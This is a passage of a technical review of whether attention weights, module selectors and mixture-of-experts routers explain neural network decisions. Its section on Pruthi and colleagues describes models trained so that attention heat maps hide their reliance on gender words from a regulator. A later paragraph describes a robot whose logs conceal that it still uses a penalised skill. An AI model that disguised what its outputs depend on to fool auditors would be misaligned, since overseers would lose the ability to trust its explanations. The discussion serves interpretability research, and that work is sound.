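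Next, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights of trained networks. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. In one negative review, "waste" had the largest weight, but shuffling changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but change the prediction by no more than 0.01 in the classification tasks. For the same review, they found weights that highlight "was" and leave the prediction essentially the same. Across the datasets, they often found weights that differed from the originals by nearly the maximum possible amount.

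The exception was the task of identifying patients with diabetes from their hospital discharge summaries. When the network predicted diabetes, shuffling its attention weights changed the prediction a lot, and adversarial weights were hard to find. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are very reliable signs of diabetes, so the prediction changes sharply if the network puts too little weight on them.

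They acknowledge that neither gradients nor leave-one-out importance is ground truth. The many irrelevant words in a text may also lower τ by adding noise, but gradients and leave-one-out importance generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention. A text may support several explanations. If a review contains both "waste" and "dreadful", either word might be enough to explain its classification, but this defence of attention is much weaker when the two words are "waste" and "was".

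### Four tests of whether the weights mean something

A few months later, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the adversarial weights did not come from any model. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the layer that computes them and searched for alternatives separately for each text. An IMDb review has 179 words on average and the output is a single number, so, unsurprisingly, many sets of weights give nearly the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides one possible explanation, so the existence of another does not make it false.

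They proposed four tests, which they ran on recurrent classifiers. In the simplest, they checked whether the network needs attention at all by giving every word equal weight during training and comparing F1 scores. The score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.964 to 0.960 on another news dataset. If equal weights do as well, there is little for the learned weights to explain. Jain and Wallace found their lowest correlations on 20 Newsgroups, so some of their most striking evidence comes from a task on which attention barely improves the score.

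The random-seed test measures how much the attention weights vary without an adversary. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting points. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews, the networks learned similar attention weights. For patients without diabetes, the weights already differed widely, so the adversarial weights for those patients are less surprising.

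The transferred-weight test takes the attention weights from a trained recurrent classifier and imposes them on a simpler network that processes each word without its context. If the weights are higher on informative words, they should help the simpler network too.

The trained adversary answers their own objection. It is a complete network that computes its own weights for every text, and its training minimises

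difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

where both differences are relative to an ordinary classifier, and a larger λ puts more pressure on the weights to differ. Wiegreffe and Pinter then used the adversary's weights in the transferred-weight test as well. The table gives the simpler network's F1 scores. The anemia task is to distinguish chronic from acute anemia in hospital records.

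| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary recurrent classifier | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler network did better with the ordinary classifier's weights than with weights it learned for itself, so the classifier's weights are not arbitrary. The network did much worse with the adversary's weights on three of the four tasks.

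The adversary's weights may still describe the adversary accurately, because its encoder could have moved the useful information to the positions they highlight. Such weights would be useless to a network that processes each word in isolation.

The trained adversary also gives Jain and Wallace considerable support. On IMDb, one adversary's weights differed from the original weights by 0.615, out of a maximum of about 0.69, and its F1 score was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the ordinary classifier. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that such adversaries should make anyone who wants the one true explanation of a prediction cautious. On the diabetes task, a difference of 0.646 lowered the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.690, so the weights there were harder to replace without lowering the score.

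The two teams disagree partly about what "explanation" means. Other explanations can exist without causing a problem if an explanation only has to be plausible, but if it has to be faithful, weights that another network can replace without loss are weak evidence of what the prediction depended on. Although neither paper's title reflects it, the experiments show that whether attention weights explain a prediction also varies by task.

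### Removing what the weights highlight

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested attention weights more directly than by comparing rankings. As with the modules at the invented door, they set a highlighted item's weight to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. This test concerns only the vectors that enter the attention layer, so the weights can't fail it just because the encoder mixes information from different items. Serrano and Smith call this the lowest standard of interpretability that attention might be expected to meet.

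Removing one item at a time gave mildly encouraging results. Removing the item with the largest weight almost always affected the output more than removing a random one, and most exceptions were near-ties. But the difference in effect was often close to zero, even when the weights differed by 0.4. Removing the top item rarely changed the decision. Repetition in the text explains some of this. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which may be enough to classify it.

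To allow for repetition, they removed items one after another until the decision changed. A good ranking should change the decision after few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with a random order and with ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In each of the 16 classifiers with an encoder, the texts where the gradient ranking changed the decision sooner outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. The attention ranking usually did better than the random order, but it often placed the decisive items too low.

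The same formula for attention weights can give a fairly good explanation or a poor one, depending largely on how much the encoder mixes the words beforehand. Some classifiers, especially those with a recurrent encoder and hundreds of weighted words, had to lose a large share of their items before the decision changed. The decision changed much sooner with an encoder that combined each word only with its close neighbours. It changed sooner still without an encoder, and there attention did about as well as the gradient or better.

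### Training the weights to mislead

In these experiments, nobody was trying to hide anything. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, considered a company that has to show a regulator its attention weights. They chose a set of "impermissible" words, such as "she" and "Mr", and added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = −λ log(1 − total weight on impermissible words)

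The penalty is close to zero when these words have almost no weight and grows without limit as their total weight approaches 1. It doesn't stop the network from using the words in other ways.

The table shows results for a recurrent classifier with λ = 0.1. In the occupation task, the classifier distinguishes surgeons from other physicians in data where gender is a strong clue. In the gender task, the pronouns alone determine the right answer. The sentiment task adds an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia to each film review, and every word of the review itself is impermissible.

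| Task | Accuracy without the words (%) | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Ordinary weight on the words (%) | Accuracy with penalty (%) | Weight with penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.4 | 0.08 |
| Gender | 63.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | below 0.000001 |
| Sentiment | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 60.6 | 0.04 |

In the gender task, the penalised classifier got every answer right with almost no weight on the pronouns, whereas a classifier that actually ignored them would get about a third wrong. Deception reduced accuracy only in the sentiment task, and even there the larger BERT model's accuracy barely changed, going from 90.8 to 90.7 per cent. The largest weight that any of its attention heads gave to the review fell from 96.2 per cent to below 0.01 per cent, so checking the heads one by one would not have exposed the deception.

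Pruthi and colleagues found two ways the networks kept using the words. Recurrent encoders passed the information to neighbouring positions before the attention layer applied its weights. When the researchers set the pronouns' weights to exactly zero after training, such a network still classified over 99 per cent of the texts correctly. A network without an encoder fell to about 50 per cent, because it had instead compensated for small weights by making the pronouns' vectors much longer. A weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 50 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 1.

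Three graduate students then judged 50 examples from each of three occupation classifiers, all of which relied on gender. When shown the ordinary heat maps, they thought gender had influenced 66 per cent of the predictions. When shown the manipulated maps, they thought it had influenced none, and they still rated those maps 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, against 3.00 for the ordinary ones. The weights of an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's also hid the influence of gender, but they mostly highlighted a single uninformative word and scored only 1.00. The study was very small, but it shows how an explanation can be both plausible and false in a setting where the difference matters.

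Attention weights can also give later layers information beyond the content of the parts they highlight. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2020) calls this a combinatorial shortcut. For instance, an attention layer could highlight a comma in positive reviews and a full stop in negative ones, so that the final layer would only need to recognise the punctuation mark. L2X did something similar when it encoded a handwritten digit in the position of a single pixel. Such shortcuts also complicate the transferred-weight test, because weights computed from the whole text may help the simpler network partly by carrying information about the answer.

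### Does sparse attention read better?

A softmax gives every word some weight, so an obvious remedy is to force most of the weights to zero. Sparsemax does this by choosing the non-negative weights that sum to one and are closest to the scores. For scores of 1.2, 0.8 and −0.5, a softmax returns weights of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10, while sparsemax returns 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, compared the two functions in text classifiers. They measured how well the attention weights agree with the gradient-based importance of the words, and how well they agree with the importance of the encoder's vectors. The table gives Kendall's τ:

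| Encoder and dataset | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | Vectors, softmax | Vectors, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, IMDb | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

With the recurrent encoder, sparse weights identify the important vectors almost perfectly. But they are mostly no better than non-sparse weights at identifying the important words, and often worse, except with the recurrent network on SST. When Meister and colleagues gradually increased the sparsity on IMDb, agreement between the weights and the important words declined. They suspect that a network with fewer vectors to choose from learns to spread information across its vectors differently. They call their analysis preliminary and note that other researchers found sparsity helpful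 by another measure.

Later work has applied sparsity to large pretrained models. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes extra training that removes most attention connections in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, while keeping its original training loss. The computation for a given task then concentrates in a few attention heads and connections. This could avoid the problem that Meister and colleagues found. Information moves between words in a transformer only through attention, so if attention is sparse in every layer, a researcher can trace the mixing that a recurrent encoder hides. The paper still warns against treating the resulting circuits as complete explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining how AI models work internally, lists attention-sparse training as a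 way to make attention patterns interpretable, with the drawback that it requires fine-tuning an already trained model.

Ordinary attention weights remain doubtful as explanations. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why language models sometimes use a word after being told not to. In the cases where most failures occurred, the model gave "do not" the same average weight, 0.006, whether it failed or succeeded. The forbidden word received 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. These averages cover many heads and could hide a difference in one of them. The paper describes attention weights as a routing signal, not a direct indicator of how the model uses information.

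None of this settles the 2019 dispute, but the recent papers suggest that researchers are moving from asking whether the weights a model happened to learn are an explanation to retraining the model until its attention is simple enough to trace.

### An Atari agent with an attention bottleneck

For an agent, one can build the attention layer so that everything the agent sees has to pass through it. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, did this for agents that play Atari video games:

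1. A vision network turns the screen into a grid of 27 by 20 cells, each with its own vector.
2. A recurrent network, which serves as the agent's memory and chooses its actions, produces four queries from its state at the previous step.
3. Each query gives every cell a weight through a softmax. The weights form an attention map.
4. For each map, the agent multiplies the cells' vectors by their weights and adds them up. The recurrent network receives the four sums, along with the queries, the previous action and the previous reward.

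Adding up the cells' vectors would normally erase the cells' positions, so each vector also includes numbers that encode where its cell is. A query can therefore match a kind of object, a place on the screen, or both.

The bottleneck did not weaken the agent overall. Its median score across 57 games was 407 per cent of a human's, compared with 285 and 45 per cent for two agents without attention.

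The design guarantees that if a cell has no weight in any of the four maps, its vector can't influence the action at that step. A heat map over an ordinary network doesn't provide this guarantee. To test how much the cells with very small weights matter, Mott and colleagues removed every weight below a tenth of the largest one in its map and let the agents play again. On four games, performance did not degrade, so the agents were evidently not getting much information from those cells.

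But the guarantee applies to cells of the grid, not to pixels on the screen. The layer sizes in the paper's appendix imply that each cell draws on a patch of about 36 by 36 pixels in the current image, which is 210 pixels high and 160 wide. The vision network also has its own memory, which lets information spread between cells over successive steps. A bright cell may therefore matter because of an object some distance away. The action can also depend on something the agent attended to several steps ago and still has in memory, even though the cell is now dark.

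### Stories told from the maps

Mott and colleagues report seeing several strategies in the maps. In most games, the weight is on the player's character, the enemies and the score. In Ms Pacman, it moves along the paths ahead of the character, apparently because the agent is checking for ghosts. In Space Invaders, it rests on points beside the player's ship, and when a bullet crosses one of these "trip wires", the ship moves away. They caution that the maps may not fully explain a decision.

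To test whether attention leads to action, researchers added a fish to the images of Seaquest, a game about shooting fish from a submarine. The fish appeared at a time and place that never occurred in training. The agent attended to it, moved towards it and fired. The fish existed only in the image, so the shot could not destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again. This shows that the agent responds to fish and not just to a memorised schedule, but it doesn't show that the response depended on the high attention weights around the fish. To test that, one could leave the fish on the screen, set those weights to zero, and check whether the agent still fires.

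Another of their tests casts some doubt on the story about Ms Pacman. They blurred one small area of the screen at a time and mapped the effect on the agent's outputs, which gives a saliency map. Like the gridworld agent, this agent has a critic that predicts its future score. Blurring the area around the character mainly affected the choice of action. The attention map that scans further ahead matched the areas that affected the predicted score. In that example, the agent does seem to examine distant paths, but "it turned left because it saw a ghost further along" is probably the wrong explanation of its move.

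Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that the explanations researchers draw from saliency maps of agents are often subjective and impossible to refute. They proposed treating each explanation as a hypothesis and testing it with counterfactuals, situations that differ from the original in a specific way. They applied this method to three types of saliency map on Atari games and concluded that the maps are better suited to exploring an agent's behaviour than to explaining it.

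A researcher could test the trip-wire explanation by moving a bullet. If the explanation is right, the ship should dodge when the bullet is on the wire but not when it is just short of it. A researcher could also try a bullet that crosses the wire but will miss the ship. If the ship still dodges, the wire explains the movement better than the danger does. These tests could refute versions of the explanation, whereas watching more videos of the attention map could not.

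### What carries over to a selector over modules

Different weights can also produce the same actions in a modular agent, but the weights usually have less freedom to vary, because an agent tends to have fewer modules than actions. A good test, based on Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary, would be to freeze the modules and train a second selector to reproduce the agent's actions with weights as different as possible. If the second selector succeeds in many situations, the original weights are a poor guide to why the agent acts as it does.

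The test for **unnecessary selection** applies fully to modular agents. If an agent with equal, fixed weights performs as well as one with a learned selector, the selector's choices can't explain the performance. This test takes only one extra training run, so it makes sense to do it before interpreting any plot of the weights.

**Trained deception** can also occur in a modular agent if at least one module is still learning. Suppose the household robot has a skill that works fast but drives too close to people, and the manufacturer penalises the selector for using it. The general policy can learn to imitate the skill. The log would then show the general policy in control, while the robot drives exactly as before. An auditor would have to test what the general policy does, because its name and weight would not show that it had learned to imitate the skill.

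A module can make up for a small weight only if its output can grow. A word's vector can grow longer to offset a low weight, but a module's action probabilities can't exceed 1. A module that returns probabilities therefore never contributes more than its weight, unless a rule removes actions after the blend. At the invented door, the probability of toggling was 0.437, so a module with a weight of 0.01 could have been responsible for at most about 2 per cent of it. Modules that return hidden activations have no such limit, so one with a small weight may still make a large contribution.

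If a network has further layers after the blend, the weights can carry a hidden signal that those layers decode, which is the kind of shortcut Bai and colleagues describe. This can't happen if blending the action probabilities is the last step. Even then, the selector alone can determine the action, as it does when each module always returns one fixed action.

Interpretations of attention weights need the same tests whether the weights are on words, screen cells or modules. "The agent uses the unlock skill until the door opens, then walks to the goal with its learned policy" is a hypothesis, like the one about trip wires. An experimenter could test it by starting the agent in front of an already open door, with everything else unchanged, and checking whether the weight still goes to the unlock skill.

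**Mixing before selection** matters much less when modules output actions directly. The vector at "waste" may contain information from half the review, but the probability that the unlock skill gives to "toggle" comes from that skill alone, as does the skill's contribution to the blend. However, the skill receives the agent's whole view, so its weight doesn't show whether it responded to the door, the key or a wall. Mixing matters more in neural module networks, because the word vectors their modules receive already contain information from the rest of the sentence. It matters even more in mixture-of-experts language models, where experts receive vectors that many earlier layers have mixed and return vectors that later layers will mix again.

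## Which experts a language model picks, and whether the pattern can be read

A mixture-of-experts language model selects experts separately for every token in each of its expert layers. gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, has 24 such layers with 32 experts each, and it uses four experts per layer for each token. A text of 100 tokens therefore involves 2,400 selections and 9,600 uses of an expert. A log of these selections identifies the experts only by number, and researchers disagree about what the experts do.

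### The mixture-of-experts layer

Inside a transformer, each token has a vector, and every layer updates it by adding something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. A mixture-of-experts layer computes its addition as follows:

1. The router has one list of learned numbers for each expert. It multiplies the token's vector by each list, entry by entry, and adds up the products, which gives every expert a score.
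2. A softmax turns the scores into selection weights.
3. The layer runs the k experts with the largest weights and skips the others.
4. It multiplies each selected expert's output by that expert's weight and adds up the results.
5. The layer adds this sum to the token's vector, and the next expert layer starts again with its own router and experts.

Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and the scores are 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. The softmax gives weights of 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03, so the first two experts run. The formula in *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) uses their weights unchanged, while the one in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) rescales them to sum to one, which gives 0.73 and 0.27. In both cases, the choice of experts is hard, so the third contributes nothing even though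 its score is only half a point below the second's. The mixing is soft, because the layer combines the outputs of the two chosen experts according to their weights.

Experts return vectors rather than probabilities, so an expert's weight alone doesn't measure its contribution, as with attention over words. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) points out that a selected expert may even return a vector close to zero. It measures an expert's contribution as its weight multiplied by the length of the vector it returns.

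A routing log can also omit experts that were used. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for instance, the router selects from 64 experts per layer, but two shared experts process every token without being selected.

### Load balancing

Without any correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the others hardly learn anything. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective. Ternovtsii and Bilak's version sets a floor and a ceiling. If fᵢ is the average selection weight of expert i over a batch (the texts that the model processes before each update), the expert's penalty is

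max(0, floor − fᵢ)² + max(0, fᵢ − ceiling)²

With 256 experts, an equal share of the router's weight is 0.39 per cent each. Ternovtsii and Bilak set the floor at 0.05 per cent and the ceiling at 0.40, so an expert incurs a penalty almost as soon as it exceeds an equal share. Suppose one expert is the best at handling numbers, and numbers make up 2 per cent of a batch. If the router gave that expert nearly all the weight for every number, its average share would be about five times the ceiling. The penalty would push some of the numbers towards less suitable experts.

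The penalty applies only during training, but it shapes the scores that the router computes afterwards. A number may go to expert 12 because expert 12 suits it, or because the better expert was overloaded during training, and the log looks the same in both cases. The selector may therefore choose a module for a reason unrelated to the input.

Load balancing may also stop experts from specialising in a subject. Lasy and colleagues argue that a single text is mostly about one subject, so a small batch covers few subjects, and the router has to spread each subject over many experts to keep them all in use. This argument depends on batch size, so it may not apply to OLMoE, a small open model that appears in several of these studies. OLMoE was trained on batches of four million tokens, which probably cover many subjects.

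### Four accounts of what the experts do

Four studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about the resulting pattern. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks. Lasy and colleagues find that each expert serves many unrelated features of the text. Wang, Xu and colleagues report in *The Illusion of Specialization* that a small group of experts dominates regardless of the subject. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey argue in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that single experts are hard to read but that sequences of experts across layers are not.

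The studies examine different uses of an expert, which accounts for much of the disagreement:

| Study | Uses of an expert that it examines | Main texts |
|---|---|---|
| Herbst and colleagues | Passages in which the expert's contribution is largest | The Pile, a large mixed collection |
| Lasy and colleagues | Any token that the router sends to the expert | The Pile |
| Wang and colleagues | The expert's average weight at the last token of a prompt | Exam questions |
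| Ye and colleagues | Tokens for which the expert has the largest weight, over nine layers in a row | Web text in English, Chinese and Spanish |

### Labels for single experts

Herbst and colleagues first looked at neurons, the individual numbers that an expert computes before producing its output. They chose 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code, and tested how well a simple classifier could detect each one from only a few neurons. They compared 12 models, some with experts and some without. In the models with experts, a single neuron from the best expert was often nearly enough. The models without experts usually did worse with one neuron but caught up as the classifier received more neurons.

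The comparison somewhat favours the experts. The test for each expert included only tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done part of the sorting. If nine-tenths of those tokens belonged to the concept, a classifier that always answered "yes" would have an F1 score of 0.95. Parameter count is a less likely explanation for the result, because OLMoE also did better than an ordinary network from the same family with about as many total parameters.

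They then labelled every expert in 14 layers of three models. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages where it contributed most, along with the words its output made more likely at those points. A language model wrote a one-sentence label from this material. A second model received the label and 20 new passages, ten of which were passages where the expert was active, and had to pick out the ones that fitted the label. Most labels reached an F1 score above 0.8.

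The labels describe jobs that are much narrower than a subject:

- An expert in OLMoE's first layers completes chemical and biological word endings such as "-amine".
- An expert in its last layers closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.
- An expert in the model ERNIE-4.5 responds to conjunctions such as "and" and makes likely continuations more probable, such as "like" after "boots and the".
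- An expert late in Qwen3-30B-A3B deals with the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

Such a label can't describe everything the expert does. OLMoE uses 8 of its 64 experts for each token, so an average expert handles one token in eight, but fewer than one token in eight involves closing a bracket in LaTeX. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128, so an average expert there handles one token in sixteen, and hardly any of those can concern Iranian districts.

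Suppose one token in every thousand closes a LaTeX bracket, and the router sends that token and 124 others to the "bracket expert". When that expert appears in the log, the chance that the model is closing a bracket is 1 in 125. The label may well be right about the tokens on which the expert has its largest effect. But because the router chooses the same expert for so many other tokens, there is little support for saying that the model closed a bracket because the bracket expert was chosen.

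### Breaking a choice down into features

Lasy and colleagues tried to describe all the tokens that an expert receives. Their method, RouterInterp, depends on sparse autoencoders. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in vector space. A single neuron then takes part in many concepts, so we learn little from reading it alone.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network meant to undo this mixing. Its first half turns a token's vector into a much longer list of numbers, keeps the largest few and sets the rest to zero. Its second half uses those few to approximate the original vector, and training reduces the error. For gpt-oss-20b, the vector has 2,880 numbers and the list has 131,072, of which 64 or 128 are typically active for a token. Because so few can be active at once, many entries in the list come to stand for something recognisable,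 such as words for injuries. Researchers call these entries features.

RouterInterp uses the features in three steps:

1. **Find the features that lead to an expert.** For each token, the method takes the expert's margin, which is its score minus the score it has to beat. In the example with scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, the second expert has to beat 0.5, so its margin is 0.5. If a feature added 0.7 to that expert's score and nothing to the others, removing it would lower the margin to −0.2, and the third expert would run instead. RouterInterp estimates such effects from gradients and keeps up to 45 features per expert, without assigning any feature to two experts.
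2. **Collect examples.** For each feature, it gathers passages in which the feature is active and the router selects the expert, and others in which the feature is active but the router doesn't.
3. **Write a description.** A language model turns these groups of passages into a single description of when the router selects the expert.

The description of one expert in the twelfth layer of gpt-oss-20b lists words for injuries such as "bruised", code and scientific notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. Lasy and colleagues propose that such odd combinations arise because features that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering, whereas related features would often be active at the same time.

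To measure how mixed the experts are, the researchers took the 20 features that best predict each expert and sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 topic clusters. The 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. The researchers argue that if each expert had one coherent domain, its features would share a single cluster, while random features would occupy about 16.6. A single cluster is a demanding standard, since a domain as broad as medicine might well cover several of the 50. The results still suggest that experts handle some related topics but also many unrelated ones.

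### What RouterInterp's score leaves unexplained

Lasy and colleagues tested each description on 100 passages with highlighted tokens. In 15 of them the router had sent the highlighted tokens to the expert, and in the other 85 it had not selected the expert at all. A language model had to pick out the 15 from the description. The table gives the average F1 scores:

| Source of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
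|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Labels by the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

RouterInterp does best, but its score of 0.49 is modest. The version with 64 active features had an average precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.64 on gpt-oss-20b. A typical description would therefore identify about 10 of the 15 passages and wrongly include about 11 of the other 85.

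Some of the loss occurs before anyone writes a description. The autoencoder for the sixteenth layer fails to reproduce about a fifth of the variation in the vectors, and whatever it misses may have affected the choice. More seems to be lost in the wording. In the twelfth layer, a statistical classifier predicted the routing from the active features with an F1 score of 0.73, compared with about 0.46 for the descriptions, although the two tests aren't identical. The router's calculation can be inspected in full, since it only multiplies and adds, but it is difficult to express thousands of multiplications in a paragraph that a person can use.

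The test's negative passages never involve the expert, so it also doesn't measure whether the description can explain why one word in a sentence went to the expert and the next didn't. Even a perfect score would mean only that the description predicts when the router selects the expert, not what the expert then does to the token.

For a single token, the features can explain the choice of expert better than the expert's description does. If "diode" goes to the expert above, we can check whether the feature for electronic components pushed that expert's margin above zero. We can't learn this from the expert's number alone, because the log would show the same number for "bruised".

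The low scores for Herbst and colleagues' labels are compatible with the scores above 0.8 that they reported themselves, because the tests differ. Answering "yes" every time would score 0.67 on their test, which had ten positive and ten negative passages, but 0.26 on the newer one. They also drew their positive passages from the expert's largest contributions and told the scoring model to accept a rough fit, whereas Lasy and colleagues required a match with a specific pattern. Both sets of scores could be right if an expert has a recognisable job where its contribution is largest and does a mixture of other work elsewhere.

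The newer test imitates reading a routing log, because a log contains every selection and not just the striking ones. Lasy and colleagues' account is therefore the better guide to interpreting a selection. To explain a particular output, it would also help to know how large the expert's contribution was. When it was very large, the narrow labels may be more useful.

### Subjects and the standing committee

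These accounts don't support the popular idea that each expert handles a subject, such as mathematics or law. Lasy and colleagues tested this idea with 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile, including scientific papers and computer code. They compared each source's share of an expert's tokens with its share of the whole collection. In most cases the two shares were close, though some experts in gpt-oss-20b drew a much larger share of their tokens from a particular source.

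Wang and colleagues argue that the same few experts receive most of the routing weight in every subject. They sorted the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, a standard exam for language models, into nine domains. For each domain, they averaged the weight the router gave each expert in every layer. An expert qualified for its layer's "standing committee" only if it ranked among the top k in at least eight of the nine domains. From these candidates, they kept the ones with the best combinations of high average rank and little variation in rank across domains.

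The committees have between one and five members. In the nineteenth layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a committee of 4 of the 64 experts held 70.5 per cent of the selection weight, the highest figure in the three models Wang and colleagues studied. In some layers of the other two models, the committee held only about 14 per cent. The committees' members are the same across domains partly by definition, because an expert that served only mathematics couldn't qualify. Wang and colleagues also measured overlap without this rule, by comparing the top experts for each pair of domains. The number of experts in common, divided by the number of distinct experts in the two sets combined, averaged 0.87. With eight experts per domain, this means that two domains typically share seven or all eight.

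Wang and colleagues see a conflict between this finding and load balancing, which should have kept the experts about equally busy. They suggest that balancing works against the model's natural tendency to centralise. But by default they recorded the weights only at the last token of each question. Balancing applies to all the tokens in a batch together, so an expert can dominate one kind of position and still receive an ordinary share overall.

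The last token is also an unusual place to look for differences between subjects. Prompts for multiple-choice questions often end with the same text, such as "Answer:". If these did, the router received nearly the same input at the same stage of the same task, whether the question was about chemistry or law. The committee could then consist of experts for answering exam questions.

A second experiment by Wang and colleagues partly supports this suspicion. They repeated the analysis with DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web pages in ten languages and again found small, dominant groups, but most of the members were different. In the 14 layers for which they list both results, the groups for web pages have 28 members, and only 8 of them also belong to the exam committee of the same layer. About one would match by chance, so the two sets of groups share some common core, but most members depend on the kind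 of text.

The committees also depend on how many experts the model uses per token. When Wang and colleagues reduced that number from eight to six in OLMoE, only 39 per cent of the original members stayed in their committees. Their suggestion that balancing limits performance is also a conjecture, since they didn't train any models. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained only small models, and found that a stricter ceiling improved the models' predictions.

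A smaller claim by Wang and colleagues seems more secure. Words that structure a sentence or a question, such as "the", "which" and "suppose", went to the same committee members across domains, while technical terms went to many different experts. The evidence is a case study of a few words, but it fits the other results, in which grammar and format often affect the choice of expert more than the subject does.

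### Paths through several layers

Every layer has its own router, and Ye and colleagues call the sequence of top-ranked experts for a token in successive layers a path. They plotted the paths of 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some colons introduced a list or an explanation, some separated hours from minutes, and some marked the type of a variable in code. The three groups followed visibly different paths, although the token was always the same.

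In a larger experiment, they collected 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text and recorded each token's path through nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b. Tokens with identical paths often had related meanings. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with a similar meaning, and another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and "grasa", the Spanish word for fat.

This is compatible with the finding that each expert has many unrelated functions. "Bruised" and "diode" may share an expert in one layer, but if the next layer groups the features differently, they will probably separate there. Tokens that stay together for nine layers have to be alike in many ways. With 32 experts in each of the nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible paths, so even layers that each sort tokens loosely would produce tight groups when combined.

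Ye and colleagues also show which part of a token's vector can influence the choice. A router only multiplies the vector by one list of numbers per expert, so in gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer, it can respond to at most 32 of the 2,880 independent directions in which the vector can vary. Anything in the other directions can't affect the selection in that layer, although the selected experts still process it. This rules out some reasons for a choice with certainty, much as the robot arm's gating network could not have responded to the arm's position.

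They then trained classifiers to recover the language, the exact token and its position in the text from each part of the vector. All three were mainly in the part that the router can't respond to, especially in the middle layers. If an expert receives a lot of Spanish, the router may therefore be responding to something that often accompanies Spanish rather than to the language itself. However, the comparison is uneven, because in gpt-oss-20b the part that the router can't respond to has almost ninety times as many directions as the other part, so it can hold much more information.

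To test whether the visible part is the source of the readable groups, they sorted the tokens by similarity in each part, layer by layer, and sampled 100 of the resulting groups for each. At least 95 per cent of the groups were readable whichever part they used, but groups based on the visible part were more varied. Ten tokens from one of these groups included 4.3 different tokens on average, compared with 1.1 for the invisible part, where most groups repeated one word. The visible part therefore groups words more by function. These figures come from artificial groups, not the paths themselves. The paper also has no matching score for single experts, so it doesn't measure how much more readable a path is than a single expert.

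The paths include only the top-ranked expert in each layer, although gpt-oss-20b runs four. Ye and colleagues mention thousands of coherent groups but don't report how many of the 10 million tokens belong to one. If most tokens have a unique path, a reader who picks a token at random will usually find no group to compare it with.

A readable path also may not explain the output. Each router chooses experts based on the token's vector, which contains information about meaning, so the choices will reflect meaning to some extent even if the experts hardly differ. Showing that the path matters requires forcing the token onto a different path and seeing the output change.

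### Routers designed for readability

The studies so far interpret routers that developers built for efficiency. Ternovtsii and Bilak changed the router itself. In their design, each expert has a "semantic anchor", a learned vector of the same length as the token's vector, and its score is

score = τ × cosine of the angle between the token's vector and the anchor

where τ is a learned number that controls how sharply the weights differ. KIAN, the gridworld agent that weights its policies by attention, also scores them by a cosine.

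A cosine router differs from an ordinary router mainly in ignoring vector length. An ordinary router's list of numbers for an expert is also a vector, and the expert's score is the cosine multiplied by the lengths of both vectors. Suppose two experts have cosines of 0.6 and 0.3, but the second expert's vector is three times as long. If the other lengths are 1, an ordinary router gives the second expert the higher score (0.9 against 0.6), while a cosine router selects the first. With a cosine router, a reader doesn't have to account for the length of each expert's vector.

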